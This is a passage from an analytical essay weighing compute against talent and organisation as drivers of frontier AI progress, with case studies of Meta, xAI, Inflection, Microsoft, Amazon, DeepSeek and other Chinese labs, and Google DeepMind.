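The other choice concerned how Behemoth, a mixture-of-experts model, sent tokens to its 16 experts, the parts of the network that take turns to work. In most such models a small routing network picks the best experts for each token. Some experts then get too many tokens, and the chips that hold the others have to wait. Meta reversed the choice and let each expert take a fixed number of tokens. With 128,000 tokens in a training step and an average of one expert per token, each expert takes

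1 × 128,000 / 16 = 8,000 tokens

All the chips are then equally busy, which raises utilisation. But several experts may take the same token while other tokens get none. The method also works poorly in a finished model, which writes one token at a time and so gives its experts almost nothing to choose from. Meta switched to the usual method partway through the run. Patel and colleagues say that this is common with such models, but that Behemoth ended up clearly worse than if Meta had used the usual method from the start. Choosing a method that kept the chips busier may therefore have made the whole run less useful.

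Meta also switched its data during the run, from public collections of web pages to pages it had crawled itself. The new data should have been better, but the team had never tested its cleaning process at that scale and struggled to remove duplicates. Finally, researchers were pursuing competing designs and no leader chose between them, and some ideas went into the model without proper testing.

Patel and colleagues present this as their belief and name no source. If they are right, Meta could run the machines but lacked research judgement and someone to exercise it. More chips might have allowed more tests, but the team had no good test for long texts and nobody to act on the results.

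### What Meta bought

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and tests to AI laboratories. Zuckerberg put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, describes the purchase as a way to hire Wang and the best of his evaluation staff. Meta spent over $1 billion more to buy out the venture fund of two other recruits, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. By the end of June it had reportedly hired at least 14 researchers from rivals, mostly from OpenAI.

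According to Patel and colleagues, Meta typically offered these researchers $200 million over four years, or $50 million a year. A million H100-equivalents cost about $11.7 billion a year at $1.34 an hour each, Epoch's estimate of what Meta paid for rented compute. One such researcher would therefore cover their pay by making those chips 0.4% more productive, and a group of 14 would do so by making them 6% more productive. Some leading people at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars, so even Meta couldn't hire everyone it wanted.

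In *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*, the venture firm Sequoia Capital saw Meta's campaign as a sign that large clusters were no longer enough and talent was the new bottleneck. Sequoia had invested in Safe Superintelligence, a young laboratory whose main asset was its researchers.

Meta also put its existing employees to work on the problem. In May 2026 it assigned about 3,000 engineers to write tasks for reinforcement learning, and it had begun recording employees' screens, keyboards and mouse movements so that the tasks would resemble real office work. Good tasks are slow to make, because a model learns nothing from a task that is too easy or from one so hard that it never succeeds. Kan and colleagues report that Mechanize, a company that sells such tasks, expects a well-paid software engineer to produce one good task a week. At that pace Meta's 3,000 engineers would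 make about 150,000 a year. Laboratories pay $5,000 or more for a decent coding task, so a year's output would be worth about $750 million or more. Meta can improve its models this way largely without owning more chips, but few companies have thousands of engineers to spare.

### How close the Muse models came

The new laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026, ten months after the Scale deal. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) states that the company rebuilt its AI software from the ground up in nine months. Meta kept the model small so that it could check each generation before training a larger one. With Behemoth, it had gone straight to an enormous model with untested parts.

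Muse Spark didn't reach the frontier, and an executive told Bloomberg at the launch that Meta hadn't expected it to, according to Futurism's *Missing Spark*. Kan and colleagues found that it trailed two downloadable Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on most benchmarks. The newsletter Understanding AI suspected that even the model's good scores overstated its usefulness. In the newsletter's view, Anthropic and OpenAI are better at post-training, and Zuckerberg may not be able to build a team that matches theirs, however much he spends.

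Three months later, Kan and colleagues judged Muse Spark 1.1 to be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 for general work. Anthropic had released that model in February 2026, so Meta was about five months behind. They didn't expect Meta to catch up with the leaders before the end of the year, even if everything went well.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder and a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. In an interview with Fried, Wang called them "true frontier models" (*Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). On benchmarks Meta published, they matched or beat the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta trained them at Prometheus, a group of data centres in Ohio with about a gigawatt of power.

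Two weeks later Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version of its index. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the first five places, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came sixth with 50, so Muse Wonder Full scored at most 50. Muse Wonder Full led one of the nine tests, which covers professional work with long documents and counts for 5% of the index. It got 33% of the tasks in that test fully right.

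Meta's models compare better at the cheap end of the market. In November its small model Muse Ember scored 36 on the index, level with Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). gen-ai.news' *Muse Spark Open is Meta's answer to Qwen, GLM, and Kimi* (2026) reports that Meta's downloadable model, Muse Spark Open, performs about as well as the leading Chinese ones. Meanwhile, Anthropic's next model raised the best score to 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

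In 16 months Meta went from an embarrassing failure to a model that is the best in the world at one thing but some way behind overall. That is quick progress for a new team, but it came more than two years after Llama 3, when Meta was last close to the frontier.

Compute doesn't explain the delay well. By Epoch's central estimates, Meta had slightly more than Anthropic at the start of 2025 and slightly less at the end, so the two laboratories should have progressed at about the same speed. But Anthropic released a series of leading models, while Meta released no new large language model for a year. Compute could explain some of the delay if Meta had only half as much as Anthropic, which is near the bottom of Epoch's range. With the elasticity of 0.7 implied by Sholto Douglas's guess, Meta would then have moved at about 62% of Anthropic's speed and fallen four to five months further behind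 in a year.

Meta's chips were also poorly suited to its new laboratory. *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) describes how the company ordered a special version of Nvidia's GB200 server with one GPU for each general-purpose processor instead of two. This helped the recommendation systems, which look up a lot of stored data about users and advertisements. It was a waste for language models, because the total cost per server system was 14% higher than for the standard version, so a laboratory with a fixed budget would get about 12% fewer systems. All of Meta's GB200s were of this type.

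On Branwen's scaling line, 12% less compute raises the loss by only 0.6%, so the servers alone can't explain much. They better illustrate how an organisation can waste compute before researchers can use it. Ma and colleagues blame Meta's six-monthly performance reviews, after which the company dismisses the lowest-rated 10 to 15%. In their view, this makes managers prefer quick, visible projects, and few people challenge bad decisions. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with current and former employees, also reports internal politics and criticism of Wang's inexperience.

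Much of this account depends on SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to investors and relies on unnamed sources. A co-author of its July article shares a home with Douglas, who now works at Anthropic. SemiAnalysis has also been wrong recently. In August, *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) said that Meta and xAI would probably both pass Google in model quality by the end of 2026, but neither was ahead of Google on the October index.

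Meta has continued to spend. New Market Pitch's *What is happening inside Meta's AI unit?* puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $125 billion to $145 billion, and another SemiAnalysis article says that most of the additional compute goes to the new laboratory. Kan and colleagues expect Meta as a whole to have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of the year. If that happens, 2027 will be a much better test than 2025 of how much chips can help this team.

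### xAI and Colossus

Musk founded xAI in 2023 without any chips. The company rented 20,000 H100s from Oracle to train Grok 2, and then built Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee. The first 100,000 chips were running by September 2024. Epoch estimates that the second 100,000 were running by February 2025, and that a second site, Colossus 2, had 110,000 newer and faster chips running by October.

The models improved about as quickly. Grok 3 reached first place on LMArena in February 2025. In July Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. That was two years after Musk announced the company and ten months after Colossus started up. xAI says it used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as on Grok 3.

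xAI is the strongest case for the compute explanation, but it also started with very good people. Its twelve founders included Igor Babuschkin, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI; Christian Szegedy from Google; and Jimmy Ba, who co-invented the training algorithm that most laboratories then used. They could also build on years of published work. xAI's Colossus therefore shows what a large cluster can do for an experienced team that already knows roughly what to build.

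xAI didn't keep its lead. In August 2026 Grok 4.6 scored 61 on an older version of the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, as Cole (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Launches Grok 4.6 With 61 on AI Index*. (Scores from different versions aren't comparable.) On the October version no Grok model was in the first six. In November Musk was asked how the unreleased Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5, and he replied "Not as good", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). He predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, without giving any test results. The admission is more credible than the forecast, since Musk had nothing to gain from it.

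The founders' departures are one possible reason for the decline. Kyle Kosic went to OpenAI in 2024, and Szegedy left in February 2025. Babuschkin left in August 2025, a month after Grok 4 came out. By February 2026, when SpaceX bought xAI, half of the twelve founders had left, including Ba, and more left that spring. Musk has since said that engineers from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, helped xAI replace much of its software for reinforcement learning and for running models. The new software may be faster, but xAI also loses code that its former staff had debugged.

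Compute could also explain the decline. xAI's fleet tripled during 2025, but its rivals' fleets grew faster, so xAI went from having as much compute as Anthropic to having about half as much. With an elasticity of 0.7, this would have set xAI back two to three months over the year. The founders left during the same period, and the two effects can't be separated using public information.

In 2026 SpaceX began renting its chips to competitors. Since May Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, the data centre that xAI built in 122 days, and part of Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month for another 110,000 chips from October. Together these contracts are worth $26 billion a year.

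Anthropic may be willing to pay more for the chips than they are worth to SpaceX because it can do more with them than xAI can. But SpaceX also built very quickly and may have had more capacity than its laboratory was ready to use. Epoch estimates that xAI still had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s in mid-2026, nearly as much as Anthropic had used at the end of 2025, yet xAI was still behind in the autumn.

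### Inflection, Microsoft and Amazon

Inflection had money, chips and experience. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan, formerly a leading DeepMind researcher, and the investor Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion and announced a cluster of 22,000 H100s, more than Meta later used for Llama 3. Inflection had about 70 employees, so the cluster amounted to over 300 chips per person.

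On 7 March 2024 Inflection released a model that, by its own tests, reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. A small, skilled team with a large cluster had come close to GPT-4 a year after OpenAI released it. But Inflection lacked a way to pay for the next, much larger model. Its free chatbot, Pi, had only about a million daily users and earned little. On 19 March Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, which hired most of the staff and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models.

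Suleyman then had the backing of one of the richest companies in the world. In August 2025 Microsoft released a preview of MAI-1, a large language model his group had trained on about 15,000 H100s. It entered LMArena in 13th place. The run used fewer chips than Inflection had ordered two years earlier, which suggests that Microsoft wasn't trying very hard to overtake OpenAI. It had little reason to, because it could already use OpenAI's models in its products. Until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI also stopped it from pursuing general intelligence on its own. Epoch notes that since April 2026 Microsoft no longer has to share the revenue from selling access to OpenAI's models. Kan and colleagues think it has nevertheless made poor use of this advantage.

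Amazon is in a similar position with Anthropic, in which it has invested billions. Amazon's largest AI site, in Indiana, had about 700,000 of the company's own Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s, and Epoch presumes that Anthropic is the main or only user. Amazon also develops its own Nova models, which it introduced in December 2024. Earlier that year it had hired David Luan and part of his team from Adept. Amazon reorganised its AI work under a cloud executive, Peter DeSantis, in December 2025, and Luan has since left.

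In October 2026, neither Microsoft nor Amazon had a model that was in the top six on the Artificial Analysis index or ranked first on any of its nine tests.

### Comparing the cases

| Company | Chips or money | When | Best independent result | Time taken | Changes of staff and leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI; 1 million H100-equivalents | June 2025; end of 2025 | First in one of nine tests, at most 50 points overall against the leader's 58 (October 2026) | 16 months from the Scale deal | New laboratory under Wang; hires from OpenAI and others |
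| xAI | 100,000 H100s, then 200,000 similar chips | September 2024; February 2025 | First on the Artificial Analysis index (July 2025) | 2 years from its founding, 10 months from the first chips | Half the founders gone by February 2026 |
| Inflection | $1.3 billion; 22,000 H100s announced | June 2023 | None near the top; close to GPT-4 in its own tests | 2 years from its founding | Leaders and most staff left for Microsoft in March 2024 |
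| Microsoft | About 15,000 H100s for MAI-1 | By August 2025 | 13th on LMArena (August 2025) | 17 months from Suleyman's arrival | Suleyman and most of Inflection's staff joined in 2024 |
| Amazon | 470,000 H100-equivalents, mainly for Anthropic | End of 2025 | Outside the first six on the index (October 2026) | Not there 22 months after the first Nova model | Adept's team joined in 2024; new head in December 2025 |

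Of the five companies, only xAI reached first place. It was also the only one that bought a very large cluster and gave nearly all of it to one model team from the start. Five companies are too few to support a firm conclusion, especially as the results come from different rankings. LMArena measures which answers people like, and Artificial Analysis changes its tests as models improve.

Microsoft and Amazon could both profit from a partner's models, and they may have reasonably judged that renting chips to the best laboratory pays better than competing with it. Their poor models are therefore evidence of what they chose to do with their chips, but only weak evidence of what they, or a more determined company, could have done.

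The two companies that clearly did aim for the frontier bought chips and hired people at the same time. Meta quadrupled its laboratory's compute in the year it replaced its leaders and hired researchers from its rivals, so its recovery fits all three explanations. The growth in compute looks less important because OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute grew faster. Meta's compute shrank relative to theirs during 2025, yet the company went from abandoning Behemoth to leading one test in late 2026. This suggests that the new team and the slower, more careful plan mattered more. But Meta's old team might also have recovered with another year, better data and the methods that other laboratories had published in the meantime.

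## Whether skilled teams can reach the frontier with few chips

Meta and xAI bought chips on a scale few companies can match. If skilled people are the limit, a laboratory with an excellent team and few chips should also come close to the leaders. Chinese companies are the best test of this, because the United States has restricted their access to the most advanced chips since 2022.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million run

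DeepSeek, which grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released its V3 model in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company trained it on 2,048 H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

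V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion work on each token. It processed 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used for GPT-4. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of 2024.

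Many people took DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for the whole cost of catching up with the Americans. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day in January 2025, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But DeepSeek had stated in its paper that the figure excluded earlier research and all the experiments on design, algorithms and data. If the final run took the same share of research and development compute as at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax (9.6 to 22.6%), the total compute cost was between $25 million and $58 million. That estimate still excludes salaries, and it assumes DeepSeek could rent chips only for the hours it used them. Keeping 2,048 chips for a full year at $2 per chip per hour costs $36 million.

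The V3 training run itself used about as much compute as one would expect. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies ordinary scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and gets about 2.5 million chip-hours, so DeepSeek hadn't found a way around the scaling laws.

DeepSeek's engineers did save compute in several ways. Most of the saving came from using only 37 billion parameters for each token, but this works only if the router spreads the tokens evenly among the experts. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus, which the software lowers after each training step if the expert is overloaded and raises if it is underused. The bonus affects which experts the router picks, but not how heavily their outputs are weighted. Uneven loads had also led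 Meta to choose the routing method that hurt Behemoth.

DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed compared with the usual 16-bit ones. Eight bits cover only a narrow range, so a single extreme value can make the software round all the others badly. The engineers limited the damage by scaling the numbers in small groups. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding products, which caused errors of almost 2% in one test. Their software therefore moved the partial sums to more precise circuits at short intervals. In trial runs on two smaller models, training with 8-bit numbers changed the loss by less than 0.25%.

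The experts were on different servers, and exchanging data between servers took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's scheduling software, DualPipe, let the chips process one piece of data while sending another. The router also sent each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduced the traffic.

All this work got the chips to a fairly ordinary speed. In pre-training they delivered about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or half that share of their 8-bit peak. The 16-bit figure is at the top of the range that Denain and Wu assumed for such chips. DeepSeek's engineers deserve credit for reaching this speed with slow connections and a design that needs a lot of communication, but they didn't get several times as much arithmetic out of each chip as other laboratories do.

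### The people who built it

Johnston and Zegart's *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* traced the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published their update, which covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. In the original study, only 24% had ties to the United States, and most of those had spent one year there.

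The 31 people who worked on all the DeepSeek papers were experienced researchers. They averaged over 1,500 citations each in 2025, and Johnston and Zegart used this figure to rebut the claim that DeepSeek had succeeded with inexperienced staff. The median citation count for all authors has since risen from 249 to 681, partly because DeepSeek's own papers became famous.

Yi Tay learned at Google what he later used at Reka. But more than half of DeepSeek's researchers had never worked or studied abroad, so a laboratory can apparently develop much of the necessary skill without hiring from leading laboratories. DeepSeek's researchers could read published papers and practise on the company's own chips, and the company had already tested V3's basic design in its previous model, V2. However, affiliations don't show who made the important decisions, and the 80 authors who had worked or studied in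 the United States are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations.

### A tenth of the compute

A team that builds one good model may still fail to keep up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu) combined. It considers whether better ideas, copying or distillation could make up for a tenfold gap.

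A shortage of chips may push researchers to try risky ideas that could save a lot of compute. But the essay argues that laboratories with little compute are unlikely to have better people. Early-career researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for local prices. The essay also notes that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models came from OpenAI and Google. This point is weaker because it doesn't show that the inventors needed their employers' chips.

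Copying helps laboratories with few chips, but larger ones can copy just as easily, including from DeepSeek's papers. A laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day it was released would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying clearly hasn't removed their need to experiment.

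Only distillation favours the weaker laboratory, because it requires a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it, and concludes that compute is the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier, though it stresses how limited the evidence is.

### How far behind they are

Epoch AI measures the gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5 gets 150. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of both kinds of model on cyberattack tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Later results are on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

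| What the test measures | Period | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI), open-weight models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks, open-weight models | January to September 2025 | 6–10 | AISI |
| General capability (ECI), open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Cyber tasks, open-weight models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 | AISI |
| Visual reasoning about furniture assembly, open-weight models | September 2026 | About 7 | Epoch AI |
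| Cyber capability (a cyber version of the ECI), open-weight models | October 2026 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Dozens of tests, Chinese models | Late 2026 | 6.5 | 80,000 Hours |

The four-month lag in early 2026 is probably an underestimate. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up if it plausibly equals the older closed one, given the uncertainty in both scores. If the open model has to score higher, the lag grows to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public ones. And the leading companies don't always release their best models.

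In AISI's tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on short tasks that each test one skill. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

Other reports make the gap look much smaller because they give it as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate for June, and the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in October (*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). A small percentage gap can be consistent with a lag of months. If the leader scores 97% on an easy test and a rival scores 94%, the difference is 3%, but the leader may have passed 94% half a year ago.

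By late November the leading laboratories had widened their lead over Chinese ones on at least one index. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged the Chinese models.

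A lag in months can be converted into compute. Suppose the leader's compute grows fourfold a year, which is roughly what happened in 2025. Six months ago the leader had half as much as it has now. A rival with a tenth of the leader's present compute that matches the leader's model of six months ago therefore gets five times as much out of each chip as the leader did then:

10 ÷ 4^(6/12) = 5

The factor is 6.3 for a four-month lag and 4.5 for a seven-month lag. If the rival got no more out of its chips than the leader, it would be about 20 months behind.

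Epoch AI's estimates for individual models fit this. Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scored 148 on the ECI with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute. GPT-5, almost six months older, scored 150 with about 11 times as much, and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 with over 80 times as much. Epoch calls its compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative.

The factor of five is rough because Chinese laboratories may have more compute than outsiders know. They rent some of it abroad, and the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by US export controls. The factor also doesn't show how much of the efficiency came from skill and how much from following other laboratories.

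### Why following is easier than leading

DeepMind's own history illustrates Daniel Selsam's remark that knowing somebody else has done a thing makes it immensely easier. In late 2020 its program AlphaFold 2 won CASP14, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shape of proteins. DeepMind had revealed only the outline of its method. Outsiders knew that AlphaFold 2 went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a structure, that it used attention, and that one part of the network treated a molecule the same way however it was rotated. They didn't know the detailed design, exactly what the training optimised, or the tricks used in training.

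About seven months later, a small academic team published its own version, RoseTTAFold, on the same day as DeepMind's full paper. On a standard measure of how closely the predicted shapes match the real ones, it scored about 80% on the CASP14 proteins, against 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics had trained it for four weeks on 64 Nvidia V100s. Epoch AI puts this at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, about half of AlphaFold 2's compute. (That assumes the V100's ordinary 16-bit speed. If the team used the chip's faster matrix circuits, it would be nearly 6 × 10²¹, or twice AlphaFold 2's.)

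A skilled team with a few dozen chips got most of the way to DeepMind's result, knowing little more than an outline of the method and that the result was possible. The team was still well behind when DeepMind published the rest of the method. AlphaFold 2 also took only about a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. An outline would have been less useful to a university group in a field where the final training run uses 100,000 chips.

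Copying has also become faster for language models. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while DeepSeek's R1 came four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model. Epoch AI mentions a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. A lab can copy a new training method without waiting for a new data centre, as it would have to for a bigger model.

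Distillation lets a follower copy the results of training as well as the idea. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its own R1 to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Those examples contained around 4 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the text used to pre-train V3. The 32-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9%.

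A distilled model may therefore be good at what its teacher demonstrated and poor elsewhere. Companies that want strong reasoning across many kinds of work still need to do their own reinforcement learning, so distillation saves them only part of what the leader spent.

Nobody outside the Chinese laboratories knows how much they depend on distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, and blamed Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, among others. Moonshot has denied that its July 2026 model, Kimi K3, owed its performance to distillation, and credits changes to the architecture. Both companies have an interest in their version, since Anthropic wants to protect its product and supports tighter controls on China, and Moonshot wants credit for its research.

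Kimi K3's test results are consistent with distillation, in this case training on answers from Anthropic's Claude. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that, in a joint evaluation by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, K3 averaged 32.2% on a benchmark of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 did well on general benchmarks. Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about cyberattacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of this skill to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have put little effort into teaching K3 to attack computers.

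### The restrictions of late 2026

Two changes have begun to test how much these laboratories depend on other companies' chips and models. Anthropic and OpenAI have become better at blocking distillation, and since 19 November 2026 a US rule has required licences to supply Chinese companies with large amounts of advanced computing from data centres abroad.

A Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, cites unnamed people who say that Z.ai has missed its November date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because of safeguards against distillation. The new rule could delay it further. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI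 models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the loss of distillation to slow updates to existing models first, and the loss of compute to do more harm to the big pre-training runs behind new models.

If Moonshot's forecast is right, its progress could slow by half with no change in staff, which would be strong evidence for the compute explanation. Sholto Douglas's guess implies an elasticity of 0.7, at which a laboratory's speed halves when it loses about 63% of its compute. The slowdown would be close to his guess if Moonshot rents about that share of its compute abroad. But so far this is an internal forecast that one person passed on, and the safeguards against distillation arrived at about the same time, so they could also explain a slowdown.

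Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters that it says matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. If independent tests confirm this, good design has made up for some of the missing compute. Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips abroad than DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have been working with Huawei to use its Ascend chips. If Moonshot falls behind in 2027 and DeepSeek doesn't, and both had used Claude's answers to a similar extent, lost access to chips is a more likely reason than lost access to those answers.

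### What a steady lag means

A roughly steady lag fits the compute explanation if the compute gap is also steady, and Epoch interprets the record this way. Compute also helps explain why none of these laboratories has taken the overall lead. But compute alone can't explain why they are only months behind, when a tenfold gap should put them almost two years behind.

Skill explains part of the difference. DeepSeek's engineers themselves developed V3's system for balancing its experts and its 8-bit training, and both were real improvements. But if skill were the only limit, at least one of several strong Chinese teams would probably have led by now, unless the best people all work for the richest laboratories. The salaries those laboratories pay make that possible, so a persistent lag doesn't rule out skill as the explanation.

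Organisation seems to matter less among companies behind the frontier. Alibaba is a huge company with many businesses, while Moonshot and Z.ai are much smaller specialists, yet in April 2026 their best models all scored between 150 and 152 on the ECI. Meta, which is far richer and had just rebuilt its laboratory, scored 155 with Muse Spark, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Organisation may better explain why Meta got so little from its extra chips than why the Chinese companies are behind.

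The lag may also be the time it takes to see what a leader has done, work out how, and train a model. In that case, the lag would stay at several months even if the followers got more chips, and they would keep catching up without ever leading.

The clearest evidence against the compute explanation would be a laboratory that took the overall lead with a tenth of the leaders' compute and held it for a year without training on rivals' outputs. A year would give the leaders time to copy its methods and apply them with ten times the chips. The laboratory would also have to lead on private tests, to rule out tuning for public ones, and let outsiders check its compute and training data. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came closest in June 2026, when it reached first place in a ranking of models that write software with little supervision. But the ranking covered only one kind of task, and three months later Anthropic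 named Z.ai among the companies it accused of distilling Claude, which means training on its outputs.

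## What happened at Google DeepMind from 2023 to 2026

The Chinese laboratories have skilled researchers but few chips. Google DeepMind had plenty of both, yet it had to catch up with its rivals twice between 2023 and 2026.

### The merger of April 2023

On 20 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Alphabet's chief executive Sundar Pichai announced that Google would merge Brain and DeepMind into one laboratory. He said that one focused team with Google's computing resources would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI" (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain*). Demis Hassabis became head of the new Google DeepMind. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist and, according to two unnamed people, stopped managing large teams.

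In February 2026, Hassabis gave a more specific reason for the merger, telling Fortune that even Google "didn't have enough compute to have two, you know, frontier projects" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). He had come out of the merger in charge and was speaking while Gemini was doing well, so he had reason to present the merger as sensible.

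To match GPT-4, Google had to give language models a much larger share of its chips, not just pool the chips its two laboratories used for final training runs. The laboratories' largest published runs, PaLM and Chinchilla, together used only about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated training compute. On Branwen's scaling line, adding Chinchilla's compute to PaLM's would have cut the loss by about 1%, and increasing compute from there to GPT-4's level would have cut it by another 9%.

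A merger can save much more on experiments. Suppose Google has 100 units of compute for language models and gives each laboratory 50. Each spends 45 on experiments and 5 on its final run, which is about the split at OpenAI in 2024. If both laboratories are investigating the same questions, the merged one pays for the answers only once:

100 − 45 = 55

The merged laboratory can put 55 units into its final run, 11 times as much as either laboratory could before. If only half the experiments were duplicates, it can put in 32.5 units, or 6.5 times as much. The real gain would be smaller, because a bigger final run needs bigger experiments to prepare for it. Even so, a company can evidently free a lot of compute for its model team by cutting duplicate experiments, without buying more chips.

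The disadvantage of having a single laboratory is that if its leaders neglect something important, no other team in the company is likely to be working on it.

### The climb to Gemini 3

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Larry Page, stepped back from daily work in late 2019, but by 2023 he was coming to the office three or four times a week. In February 2025 he advised staff to come in at least five times a week and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" of productivity. According to Lichtenberg, Hassabis said Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" and Page was helping with strategy. A founder can also settle disputes over chips that Brain's researchers once had to settle by trading credits.

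In 2024 Google paid billions to bring back Noam Shazeer and a team of his researchers from Character.AI, the start-up he had left Google to run. Shazeer told Dwarkesh Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that he had also joined Google in 2000 and 2012. He, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals led the development of Gemini.

David Luan had said that Google would have destroyed OpenAI if it had given Shazeer half its TPUs. By the end of 2025 Google had done something similar. Shazeer was helping to lead DeepMind's main model, and Epoch AI estimated that DeepMind used nearly half of Google's running chips. Google reached first place but did not destroy OpenAI. This is a weak test of Luan's claim, because OpenAI had by then spent more than five years learning to train large models.

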